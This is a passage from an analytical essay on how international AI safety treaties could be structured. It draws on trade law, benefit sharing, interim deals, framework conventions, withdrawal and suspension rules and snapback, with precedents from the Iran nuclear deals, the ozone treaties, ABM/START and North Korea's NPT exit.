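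World trade law could be another obstacle, because it partly limits governments' ability to link trade to other issues. In 1991 a trade panel ruled against an American ban on tuna from fleets that did not protect dolphins. According to Conconi, the panel feared that any country could otherwise block imports merely because it disliked the exporter's policies. Later rulings were more lenient, and in 2001 the United States won the right to keep a similar ban on shrimp caught without protecting sea turtles. Governments can also restrict trade to protect their essential security interests, which Sweden once interpreted broadly enough to justify a quota on imported shoes. A ban on uncertified AI might therefore survive a legal challenge, especially if governments presented it as a security measure.

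Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found treaties tied to trade or finance were more likely to achieve their aims. The finding supports their plan, but governments may add trade measures mostly to treaties they already intend to enforce.

### Lowering the price of joining

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 is conditional in a different sense. Developers could train models above a compute threshold as long as AI safety institutes were satisfied with the results of audits. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. None of the treaty's listed provisions makes trade or other benefits depend on membership.

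This could reduce what a state expects to lose by joining. Suppose a state would lose 10 from a pause, as it did from the expensive compute limit in the earlier example. If it sees only a 20% chance of having to pause, it expects to lose 2, so a much smaller prize could persuade it to sign. Governments that trust their own developers should find such a treaty easier to accept than a fixed cap.

But the full burden comes later, when an institute finds a dangerous model. The government responsible would then have to stop one of its leading companies, possibly on the word of its own national institute, and could no longer discount that burden as unlikely. The prize that persuaded it to sign might then be too small to keep it in the treaty.

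Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising incentives, and say that the treaty would need both the United States and China. They do not say which benefits either country would receive. Chip exports to China are the obvious candidate, but they carry risks.

### Which benefits could an AI treaty share?

Arms treaties already reward members with technology. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies both support peaceful uses of the materials they police. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines what an AI agreement could offer. States could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money earned from AI.

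A benefit gives states a reason to join only if they cannot get it without joining, and it helps safety only if supplying it does not spread the danger the treaty is meant to contain. The main options differ greatly in how well they meet these two conditions.

| Benefit | Can members withhold it from outsiders? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud computing | Yes, apart from smuggling and rival suppliers | Yes, unless the supplier monitors their use |
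| Training methods | Only until they leak | Yes, permanently |
| Models that anyone can download | No | Yes, permanently |
| Access to models on the developer's servers | Mostly | Less, because the developer can set limits |
| Specialised tools for health or farming | Usually | Very little |
| Money | Yes | Only indirectly, if the recipient buys chips with it |

Freely downloadable models weaken every offer of access to AI. Dennis and colleagues observed in 2025 that most of the world could already use such models near the frontier. A country will not accept burdensome inspections in return for models it can already download, so the offer is worth only as much as the best models' advantage over free ones. Leading states are also most reluctant to share their best models when that advantage matters most.

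Sharing can affect the race between leading developers as well. A country that expects a share of the gains has less to fear from losing and may decide not to compete. But Dennis and colleagues also cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap and leads a country that had stayed out of the race to join it. Sharing money carries less of this risk than sharing chips or training methods.

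The problem with offering money is credibility. The UN has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of the 31 donor countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, exceeded that target. Governments that are offered a share of future AI profits have good reason to doubt they would ever receive it. Payments that begin when the treaty takes effect would be more convincing than a promise of later profits.

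Access to models on the developer's servers probably does best on both tests, because the developer can limit what users do and can cut off a country that breaks the treaty. But recipients may see the power to cut them off as a threat. Dennis and colleagues warn that once recipients' hospitals and ministries depend on a foreign model, the supplier could threaten to switch it off over an unrelated dispute.

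A powerful state could also restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relieve the shortage it created. Conconi describes a similar result from a trade model by Limão. In the model, a large country that offers a small one lower tariffs in exchange for better labour or environmental standards has a reason to raise its tariffs on all other countries, because this makes the offer worth more.

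An AI treaty could reduce this fear by letting a supplier suspend access only after a joint body has confirmed a violation. The supplier would lose some leverage, but other governments would have more reason to value its offer.

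## How can part of a package take effect early without losing the rest?

Negotiators rarely finish every part of a package at the same time. An incident hotline may be ready within months, while a compute limit with inspections could take years.

Starting the hotline early would also show each side whether the other keeps its promises. But putting one part of a package into effect early can remove a state's reason to accept the rest. Suppose state A would gain 4 from an incident-notification agreement and lose 3 from a compute limit. It would accept the two together for a net gain of 1. If notification takes effect first and permanently, A keeps its 4 whether or not it accepts the limit, so it will refuse the limit.

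Making the early part provisional can keep the rest of the package from being lost. If notification ends unless A also accepts the limit, A loses 4 by refusing and 3 by accepting, so it accepts. The threat works only if the other states would really end notification, and they may not want to because they would also stop receiving warnings. Temporary arrangements can also outlast their terms, as the SALT freeze on missile launchers did after 1977.

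Governments have put part of a package into effect early in three ways. In a provisional exchange, each side takes limited steps that it can mostly reverse and keeps its larger concessions for the final deal. In a framework agreement, states accept general duties now and leave the harder issues to a later text. The third way is to take one finished item out of stalled talks and make it permanent, as Gorbachev did with medium-range missiles in 1987.

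### Exchanging concessions in rounds

Suppose states A and B exchange concessions in rounds. In each round, B gains 5 from A's concession and loses 3 by making its own, for a net gain of 2. A gains 6 and loses 2, for a net gain of 4. A state that cheats takes the other's concession without making its own, and the exchange then ends for good.

If both states know which round is last, B will cheat in it, because cheating brings 5 and complying brings 2. A expects this and withholds its own concession. The last round is therefore worth nothing, so B has nothing to lose by cheating in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so no exchange takes place.

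The exchange can survive if neither side knows when it will end. Let p be the probability that another round follows. B expects a total of 2/(1 − p) from complying, so it complies if

2/(1 − p) ≥ 5,

which requires p to be at least 0.6. A complies if 4/(1 − p) ≥ 6, so it needs a p of only 1/3. If the talks begin to look shaky, B will be the first to cheat.

Negotiators often propose smaller steps to build trust. If A and B halve every concession, the victim of cheating loses half as much. But B's gain from cheating and the value of its future cooperation also halve, so B still needs a p of 0.6.

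Smaller steps help more if they also come more often. Suppose the talks have a 50% chance of continuing through each year. With one round a year, the chance of reaching the next round, p, is 0.5, and B cheats. If the states divide the same concessions into monthly rounds, p rises to about 0.94, and both comply. This works only if each side can detect cheating within a month.

The order of the steps also matters. If B makes its concession first and A responds only after checking it, B can no longer take A's concession without making its own. Only A is then tempted to cheat, and a p of 1/3 is enough to sustain the exchange.

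### The interim deal with Iran

The interim nuclear deal of November 2013, the *Joint Plan of Action*, used several of these devices. Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on a six-month first step that they could renew only by mutual consent.

Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%. It had been enriching uranium to nearly 20%, which takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to Katzman, Kerr and colleagues' *Iran* (2015). Iran also agreed to dilute half of its stockpile of this uranium, convert the rest to a form unsuitable for further enrichment, add no centrifuges, and halt key work on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. Inspectors gained daily access to its two main enrichment sites.

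In return, the United States and the European Union suspended sanctions on Iranian petrochemicals and trade in gold, and the United States also suspended sanctions on Iran's car industry. The six powers stopped pressing other countries to buy less Iranian oil and released some of Iran's frozen money.

Negotiators often follow the rule that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The six powers and Iran applied it to the final deal and any steps in between, but exempted the first step. Each side could therefore collect the early benefits and still reject the rest.

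Iran received $4.2 billion in eight instalments between 1 February and 20 July 2014, under a schedule published by the White House that appears in The Iran Primer's *White House* (2014). Two instalments of $450 million depended on how much uranium Iran had diluted. The last instalment, $550 million, was due on the final day and depended on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirming that Iran had met all its commitments. Iran thus had to act before it received most of the money, and it could still lose the last instalment on the final day.

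Both sides kept most of what they had to bargain with. The White House put the total sanctions relief at $6 billion to $7 billion, while Iran still could not access most of its roughly $100 billion in foreign exchange holdings. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place. Iran kept its centrifuges and continued enriching uranium to 5%. An American official estimated that the interim limits added "probably several months" to the time Iran would need to make material for a weapon.

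The two sides missed their first deadline and extended the deal several times. The first two extensions came with new terms.

| Period | New Iranian steps | Frozen money released |
|---|---|---|
| January to July 2014 | Stop enrichment above 5%; dilute or convert the 20% stockpile; halt key work at Arak | $4.2 billion |
| July to November 2014 | Turn 25 kg of the converted uranium into reactor fuel; convert about 3 tonnes of very low-enriched uranium to natural uranium | $2.8 billion |
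| November 2014 to June 2015 | Turn another 35 kg into fuel; accept more frequent and no-notice inspections of centrifuge factories; limit research on advanced centrifuges | $700 million a month |

The money came at the same monthly rate throughout, but Iran had to do more each time. It probably accepted this because waiting was expensive. Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014) reproduces an American estimate that sanctions would cost Iran $15 billion in oil revenue during the four-month extension, more than five times what it would receive. But the relief reduced the pressure somewhat. According to Katzman and colleagues, Iran's economy shrank by about 5% in 2013, then grew by about 1% in 2014, largely because of the deal.

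The six powers also made one concession they could not easily take back. UN resolutions had required Iran to suspend enrichment, but the interim text described a final deal with "a mutually defined enrichment programme". American officials insisted they had not recognised a right to enrich, while the Russian foreign minister said the agreement did recognise one. Either way, the six powers would have struggled to return to demanding no enrichment. An interim deal can therefore concede part of the final one through its wording, even when its practical steps are temporary.

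Temporary relief also turned out to be worth less than expected. American officials had forecast that easing sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and cars would bring Iran about $2.5 billion in six months. They later estimated that Iran had earned only about $400 million from petrochemical and car exports. American guidance posted on Iran Watch had warned companies that sanctions would apply to any business continuing past 20 July 2014, and few companies would rebuild a trading relationship for six months. The Arms Control Association says Iran also reportedly had trouble moving some of the released money to its own banks.

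A government that offers reversible benefits should therefore choose ones that are useful even for a short time. In an AI exchange, monthly access to cloud computing would work better than permission to build a data centre.

The IAEA confirmed that Iran had complied, and the two sides cited this compliance and progress in the talks when they extended the deal in July 2014. They concluded a comprehensive agreement in July 2015, which added a snapback procedure for restoring UN sanctions. The interim deal was only part of the reason they succeeded, but it kept Iran's programme from advancing during twenty months of talks and gave the six powers evidence of how Iran behaved under inspection.

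### Signing a framework and leaving the hard part for later

States first addressed damage to the ozone layer with an agreement that required little of them. UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) committed its parties to take "appropriate measures", do research and share information. It set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators that were causing much of the damage. A working group had not finished drafting a protocol on CFCs, so the conference that adopted the convention asked it to continue and authorised a meeting to adopt the protocol, "if possible in 1987".

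Negotiators met that date by adopting the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required a 50% cut in CFC production by 1999, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Governments later tightened the cut into a complete phase-out. According to a United Nations handbook (2018), the ozone layer is healing and is expected to recover around mid-century.

Supporters of CFC controls traded away nothing valuable to get the Vienna Convention, so they entered the next round with the same bargaining power. The convention also gave them a working group and a target date.

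The Vienna Convention probably deserves only part of the credit for the Montreal Protocol. In May 1985, two months after countries adopted the convention, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica, which made the danger much harder to dismiss. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join that the convention had not. A framework on AI safety could do similar preparatory work, but its supporters could not count on a well-timed discovery.

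When members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, they also left the hard part for later, in an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Unlike the ozone negotiators, they made the rest of the agreement depend on the annex. According to WHO's statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), countries can sign and ratify the agreement only once the annex is ready.

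As of December 2026, the WHO Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) is unfinished. Negotiators could not complete it in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2026 and asked for up to another year. They reported significant progress on 13 November, at the end of their ninth round, and plan three more rounds in January, February and March (Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026)). They now aim to finish by the assembly of May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

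Countries where new diseases appear would have to share samples and genetic sequences quickly, and in exchange they want a guaranteed share of the resulting medicines. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to be able to download the sequences anonymously. Anonymous downloads would make it very difficult to find out which companies had used a sequence and owed something in return.

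*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) found that, after the September round, some delegations saw no reason to hurry, given what was at stake. But in November, during an Ebola epidemic in Congo, the head of WHO urged members to finish the work (Deutschlandfunk, *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo*, 2026).

Making the whole agreement wait for the annex protects developing countries, because wealthy states would have less reason to compromise over medicines if the other duties took effect first. But it also delays the parts that everyone has already agreed on. Waiting makes sense when the early duties would fall mainly on states that expect to benefit from the later part, but much less sense for something like AI incident notification, which would help all parties from the first day.

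### Starting to write rules without deciding whether they will bind

On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding. A group of government experts has two years to develop the text and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

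Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most governments favoured a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The conference met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked a stronger mandate (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

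Postponing the question kept the main military powers in the talks and required almost no concession from them, since they can help write the rules and still refuse to be bound by them in 2028. Supporters of a treaty conceded more, because the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

Leaving open whether the rules will be binding could also distort the text. A government that expects them to be voluntary may accept strict wording and then insist that they stay voluntary, while one that fears they will bind may weaken every clause as a precaution. Negotiators could reduce the problem by drafting a short list of binding prohibitions alongside a longer voluntary code, so each government would know what it was accepting.

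If the talks fail, supporters could negotiate rules outside this convention. Many governments did so in the 1990s because they were dissatisfied with what it had achieved on landmines, and they completed a ban in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. This option gives supporters some leverage, though rules on autonomous weapons would achieve much less without the countries that build the most advanced ones.

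### Taking one finished item out of stalled talks

World Trade Organization members planned to accept the results of the Doha Round as a whole, but allowed agreements reached early to take effect before the rest. The main talks broke down in 2008. In December 2013, ministers meeting in Bali separated one of the least controversial subjects from the rest and concluded the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures.

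Customs reform was a good candidate for taking effect early because a country gains from speeding up customs clearance at its own borders, even if others do little. The agreement also let developing countries choose when to apply many of its provisions and make some of them conditional on receiving help.

Even so, India soon used the customs agreement as leverage. At Bali, India had also won temporary protection from legal challenges to its public food stockpiles, with a permanent solution due by 2017. In July 2014 it blocked the formal adoption of the customs agreement because it saw too little progress on food. Four months later, members confirmed that the protection would last until they agreed on a permanent solution, and India lifted its objection. The customs agreement took effect in February 2017.

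India succeeded because it acted before the other countries had secured the customs agreement. Once that agreement was in force, governments seeking farm reforms could no longer withhold it. By the end of 2015, members could not agree to reaffirm the Doha Round, and they later missed the 2017 deadline for a permanent solution on food stockpiles.

The early deal did not end the round, which had already been stalled for more than five years. Holding customs reform back would probably have preserved a bargaining chip that nobody was likely to use. The choice is harder when talks have only paused, because holding an item back might still help to finish them.

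### Limiting AI first and deciding later when to relax the limit

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes a two-stage agreement in which states would accept a compute limit immediately and decide later what must happen before they raise it. Finke assumes that the NATO members and China sign, that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and that some countries outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI.

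Finke calls the requirement for raising the limit a relaxation condition. Past treaties offer little guidance on how to write one. Finke reviewed arms and environmental agreements going back to 1922 and found none that specified how the parties would know that the agreement had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly covered what happens when a state wants to leave early.

A good condition should be accurate, meaning that states meet it only when AI development has become safe enough. It should also leave states enough control over their own policies, be verifiable by the parties, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks these four criteria in that order of importance and rates the main options as follows.

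| When states could relax the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National control | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a fixed period | Low | High | Medium | High |
| If AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Once a joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| After enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed period is easy to verify, but developers would spend it preparing to race when it ended. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could easily manipulate an incident record by causing incidents. A global project would require states to cooperate more closely than perhaps ever before, and it would still have to decide when faster development was safe.

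Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing the limit, but nobody yet knows how to define it. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make one AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its condition, states would have relaxed the limit too early.

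Finke therefore recommends letting the parties work out the conditions while the limit is in force. A new organisation would propose them during the first five years. The conditions would have to address AI systems acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A state could also withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

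Finke uses the Vienna Convention as a model for leaving the details until later. Ozone loss was slow enough for governments to do research first and impose limits afterwards, but AI develops too fast for that, so Finke would start with the limits.

This is a sensible response to how fast AI is developing, but it makes the first stage much harder to agree on. The Vienna Convention attracted states because it required little of them. Finke would ask the leading AI powers for their largest concession at the start, before they know what they must do to have the limit lifted. The five-year term is meant to reassure them.

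But the same term weakens the second stage. Since an extension needs agreement, a government that wants to resume unrestricted development can reject every proposed condition and let the limit expire. The organisation's proposals would matter only if every major party preferred them to having no limit. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the next stage if unanimity looks too difficult. That would stop a small state from blocking it, but it would not help if the United States or China refused.

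If the limit instead continued until the parties agreed to relax it, whichever state benefited most from it could keep it in place by rejecting reasonable conditions. Governments that worried about this would probably not sign, especially those that expected to catch up.

In the staged exchange, B's compliance also depends on what the second stage offers. Suppose each year of the agreement is one round. In the fifth year, B gets 5 by cheating and 2 by complying, so it complies only if the chance of a second stage is worth at least 3 to it. If the second stage would have a 90% chance of surviving each year, it is worth 20 to B, so a 15% chance of reaching it is enough. A two-year extension that everybody knew to be the last would be worth nothing, because both sides would cheat in its final year and, expecting that, in the year before.

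The parties therefore need a reason to expect cooperation to last beyond the first five years. Shared safety research or access to AI services could provide one if it continued into the second stage. The parties should also start drafting the conditions in the first year, when no government can yet gain much by waiting for the limit to expire. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks matter most and how to reduce them, and governments could do this before signing anything.

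Finke expects states to raise the limit gradually. Small increases would reduce the damage from a badly chosen condition, because the parties could stop at the first sign of trouble. But they could not fully reverse an increase, because lowering the limit would not remove the models developers had trained under the higher limit, or the copies other people had made of them.

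## How can a state keep the right to take back its concessions?

A government that accepts a compute limit will want the right to withdraw in case a rival cheats or a country outside the treaty starts to catch up. Arms treaties have long given their members this right. But withdrawing only ends a state's future duties and does not return what it has already handed over. A government that withdraws can immediately restart a paused training run, but it cannot take back model weights it has published.

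### Why states want a way out before they sign

James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over the terms and then make each other keep them. Expecting to deal with each other for a long time helps with enforcement, but Fearon points out that it also makes the bargaining harder. The longer states expect to live with the terms, the more each gains by holding out for better ones.

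Suppose two states both want a compute limit, but each prefers its own version of the rules. A state gets a benefit of 3 a year under its own version, 2 a year under the other's, and nothing while they argue. If it holds out for another year, it loses 2 and has, say, a 20% chance that the other side gives way. If the agreement will last twenty years, getting its own version is worth an extra 20, so holding out for a year gains an average of 4, more than the 2 it loses. If the agreement will last five years, the average gain is only 1, so the state does better to sign.

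A right to leave should help in a similar way, since neither side is stuck with poor terms for twenty years. It also insures a state against a change in conditions. Finke refers readers to Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) for a discussion of withdrawal terms as an incentive to join a treaty. Suppose a compute limit is worth 3 to a state in ordinary conditions, but there is a 30% chance that an outsider begins to catch up, in which case the state loses 1 for every month it remains bound. If it can leave on four months' notice, the treaty is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4, or 0.9, and the state signs. If it must give twelve months' notice, the treaty is worth −1.5 and the state refuses.

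The same right makes an agreement harder to enforce. In the earlier example, states kept a standalone compute limit only if their discount factor was at least 0.6. A government with a discount factor of 0.7 would comply, but if it thought there was a 20% chance each year that the other side would leave, its effective discount factor would fall to 0.56 and it would cheat. A state can also threaten to leave in order to reopen the bargain, as North Korea did with some success in 1993.

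### What treaty law allows

The ABM Treaty let a party withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardized its supreme interests, a clause the State Department (1972) described as standard for post-war arms control. A withdrawing party had to give notice and state what the events were. But each party decided for itself whether its supreme interests were in jeopardy, so the clause mostly gave the other side time and an explanation.

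The terms vary more than the wording suggests.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice | Reasons required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then until a party ended it | Two years | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | Three months | Yes |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | Yes |
| Interim Agreement on offensive missiles (1972) | Five years | Six months | Yes |
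| START I (1991) | 15 years, renewable | Six months | Yes |
| Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads (2002) | To the end of 2012 | Three months | No |

An expiry date lets a state leave an agreement without accusing anyone or citing an emergency. Its weakness is that everyone can prepare for the end in advance. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships, instead let any one power end the treaty for all of them with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. The other powers had those two years to plan their own shipbuilding, and none stayed bound after a rival had left.

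A state can also suspend a treaty after another party breaks it. The general rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. China is a party. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 60, if one state commits a material breach of a two-state treaty, the other can suspend or end all or part of it. If a treaty has more parties, the others can normally suspend or end the whole treaty only by unanimous agreement, but a state that the breach especially affects can suspend it between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes the position of every other party, any of them can suspend its own obligations. A compute limit would probably qualify for this exception, because a secret training run by one member changes the risks of restraint for all the others.

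Suspension matters for AI because it can let a state stop complying without waiting out the notice period. In February 2019 the United States announced that it was suspending the INF Treaty over a Russian missile and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It stopped observing the limits at once, although it remained a party until August. A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty quickly could likewise accuse another party of a breach. Under Article 65, a state must normally wait at least three months for objections, but there is an exception for cases of special urgency, and a government could easily call an AI race urgent.

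A state can lose the right to suspend if it knows about a breach and carries on as though nothing had happened. A government that learned of a secret training run from a spy and kept quiet to protect the source could risk losing that right.

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, leaving is harder. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave at any time if all the parties consent. Otherwise, under Article 56, a state can leave only if the parties intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 also allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

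Finke suggests that a non-member gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members could meet this test. But negotiators who had spent weeks discussing that danger would struggle to argue that it was unforeseen. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use the rule to escape a treaty on building dams on the Danube, and did not accept that advances in environmental knowledge had been completely unforeseen. A government that tried to justify its exit by pointing to surprising progress in AI would probably fail too. Negotiators who want to allow exit in such cases should write an exit clause into the agreement.

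Under Article 44, a state that uses a right to withdraw must leave the whole treaty unless the text or the parties allow otherwise. State A from the earlier example gains 4 from incident notification and loses 3 from a compute limit. If A can only leave both, it stays, because by leaving it would lose a net gain of 1. If the treaty lets A drop the limit alone, it does so and keeps the 4. Requiring withdrawal from the whole treaty therefore keeps the package intact in this case, but if A's loss from the limit rises to 5, A leaves and the other states lose its incident warnings as well.

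### Leaving one treaty because of another

States can also connect separate treaties through their exit clauses. The Soviet Union turned to this approach after a stricter link failed. During the START talks, it had refused to cut strategic missiles unless the United States promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for a fixed period, which it first set at 15 to 20 years and later at ten. Moscow wanted new negotiations once the period ended, while Washington insisted on an unconditional right to leave.

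Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, recalls thinking that a treaty about not withdrawing from another treaty was politically awkward and legally vulnerable. In February 1986, before he joined the talks, he suggested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that the Soviet Union stop asking the United States to promise not to leave the ABM Treaty, and instead declare that it would leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. Shevardnadze did not react, but the idea became Soviet policy three and a half years later, when Nazarkin was leading the Soviet delegation.

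On 13 June 1991, a Soviet diplomat declared that either side's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, or a material breach of it, would be among the "extraordinary events" that would justify leaving START (*Joint Statements*, 1991). The United States replied that this was "without legal or military foundation", but conceded that it could not limit the Soviet right to withdraw if Moscow believed its supreme interests were in danger. The Soviet side later issued a similar warning about American missile sales to Britain.

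A state can make this kind of declaration without anyone else's consent, which is why it could end a deadlock that had lasted for years. But the declaration is only a threat, like the one Gerard Smith made in 1972.

The United States tested the Soviet threat ten years later, when it gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. In his *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that day, Bush (2002) cited terrorists and "rogue states" armed with long-range missiles. Russia had argued that the whole framework of agreements on offensive weapons depended on the ABM Treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002). On 14 June, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.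 In the declaration, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002), Russia blamed both the American withdrawal and the American failure to ratify a set of related agreements from 1997.

Russia gave up little with this response. START II had never taken effect and probably never would have, because Russia had tied it to the ABM Treaty two years earlier. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, therefore considered the announcement more symbolic than substantive. Russia stayed in START I, the treaty the 1991 declaration applied to, until it expired in 2009.

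Russia probably stayed in START I because it still benefited from the treaty, which limited a much richer rival and let Russian inspectors into American bases. Three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, the two presidents had also signed the Moscow Treaty, which promised further cuts. Its text, printed by Outlook India, lets either side leave on three months' notice without giving a reason. The link between START and the ABM Treaty allowed the Soviet Union to sign START in 1991, but it did not stop the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty in 2002, because carrying out its threat to leave START would have hurt Russia too.

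### North Korea's one day of notice

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and later used its right to withdraw to get a better deal. In early 1993 international inspectors found signs that it had understated its plutonium and asked to see two suspected waste sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw, citing this demand and an American military exercise with South Korea. On 11 June, a day before the three-month notice period ended, it suspended the withdrawal after talks with the United States. After further talks, the United States promised in October 1994 to arrange two power reactors and annual deliveries of fuel oil in return for a freeze of North Korea's plutonium programme.

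That arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret programme to enrich uranium. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that only one day of its notice period remained, because it had served the rest in 1993.

Other governments disputed this. Many held that a new withdrawal needed a new three-month notice and statement of the extraordinary events. But the treaty gives no court or committee the power to decide, and the parties have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member. At treaty meetings, the chairs avoided the question by holding the country's nameplate themselves.

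The legal dispute made little practical difference. North Korea had already expelled the inspectors, and it held about 8,000 spent fuel rods from which it could extract plutonium. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The UN Security Council then imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, without success. Three full months of notice would have given other governments more time to organise a response, but they had none ready that North Korea feared enough to change course.

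Treaty membership had also helped North Korea gain something it could keep after leaving. The Soviet Union had required it to join in return for promised power reactors. The reactors were never built, but exporters later worried that states might acquire civilian technology as members and then withdraw. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to demand the return of nuclear equipment and materials from a state that withdrew. Recovering a reactor from an unwilling government would be difficult, but reserving this right at least makes its continued use a breach of contract.

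### How snapback worked against Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the UN lifted its sanctions in exchange for limits on enrichment. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but that would normally have required a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. The deal and Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore included a procedure called snapback. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the Council would have to vote to keep the sanctions lifted, and any permanent member could restore them by vetoing that resolution.

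1. A participant that believed another was breaking the deal complained to a joint commission, which had 15 days to resolve the matter.
2. If it failed, the foreign ministers or an advisory panel could take another 15 days. The commission then had up to five days to consider the panel's opinion.
3. A participant that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
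4. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, its president had to do so.
5. If the resolution failed, the provisions of six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again automatically.

The full process took about 65 days. Sanctions returned unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution, so no permanent member could use its own veto to protect Iran. The returning sanctions did not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had signed lawfully while sanctions were lifted. Without that protection, few firms would have done business in Iran.

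The United States abandoned the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which needed no vote. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback anyway, but almost every other Council member replied that it had given up the right when it stopped participating. A state that expects to want this power later therefore has a reason to stay in the agreement.

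Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, and had started the complaint process in January 2020. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, largely because the snapback power would expire on 18 October. They offered to postpone that date if Iran resumed talks with the United States, accounted for its enriched uranium, and let inspectors back into its nuclear sites, which Israel and the United States had bombed in June. They judged that Iran had not done enough. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes out of fifteen, when it needed nine. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions' return by six months also got four. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, Greenwich time.

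Legally, snapback worked as its designers intended, and Russia and China could not block it. But both refused to recognise the restored sanctions, which work only if governments apply them. The European Union restored its own sanctions on oil, banking and transport. Iran recalled its ambassadors from the three European capitals, and in November it ended an inspection arrangement it had reached with the IAEA in September. Snapback could restore the sanctions the UN had lifted, but it could not undo Iran's nuclear progress. Iran had spent years learning to run advanced centrifuges, and inspectors could no longer locate its stock of highly enriched uranium with confidence.

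Negotiators could use a similar rule for AI benefits that need renewing, such as access to cloud computing. If access lapsed unless the members voted to continue it, a violator's friends could not protect it by blocking a decision. But if the power to withdraw a concession expires on a known date, its holder has a reason to use it just before then, even if waiting might have produced a better settlement.

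### How much notice should an AI treaty require?

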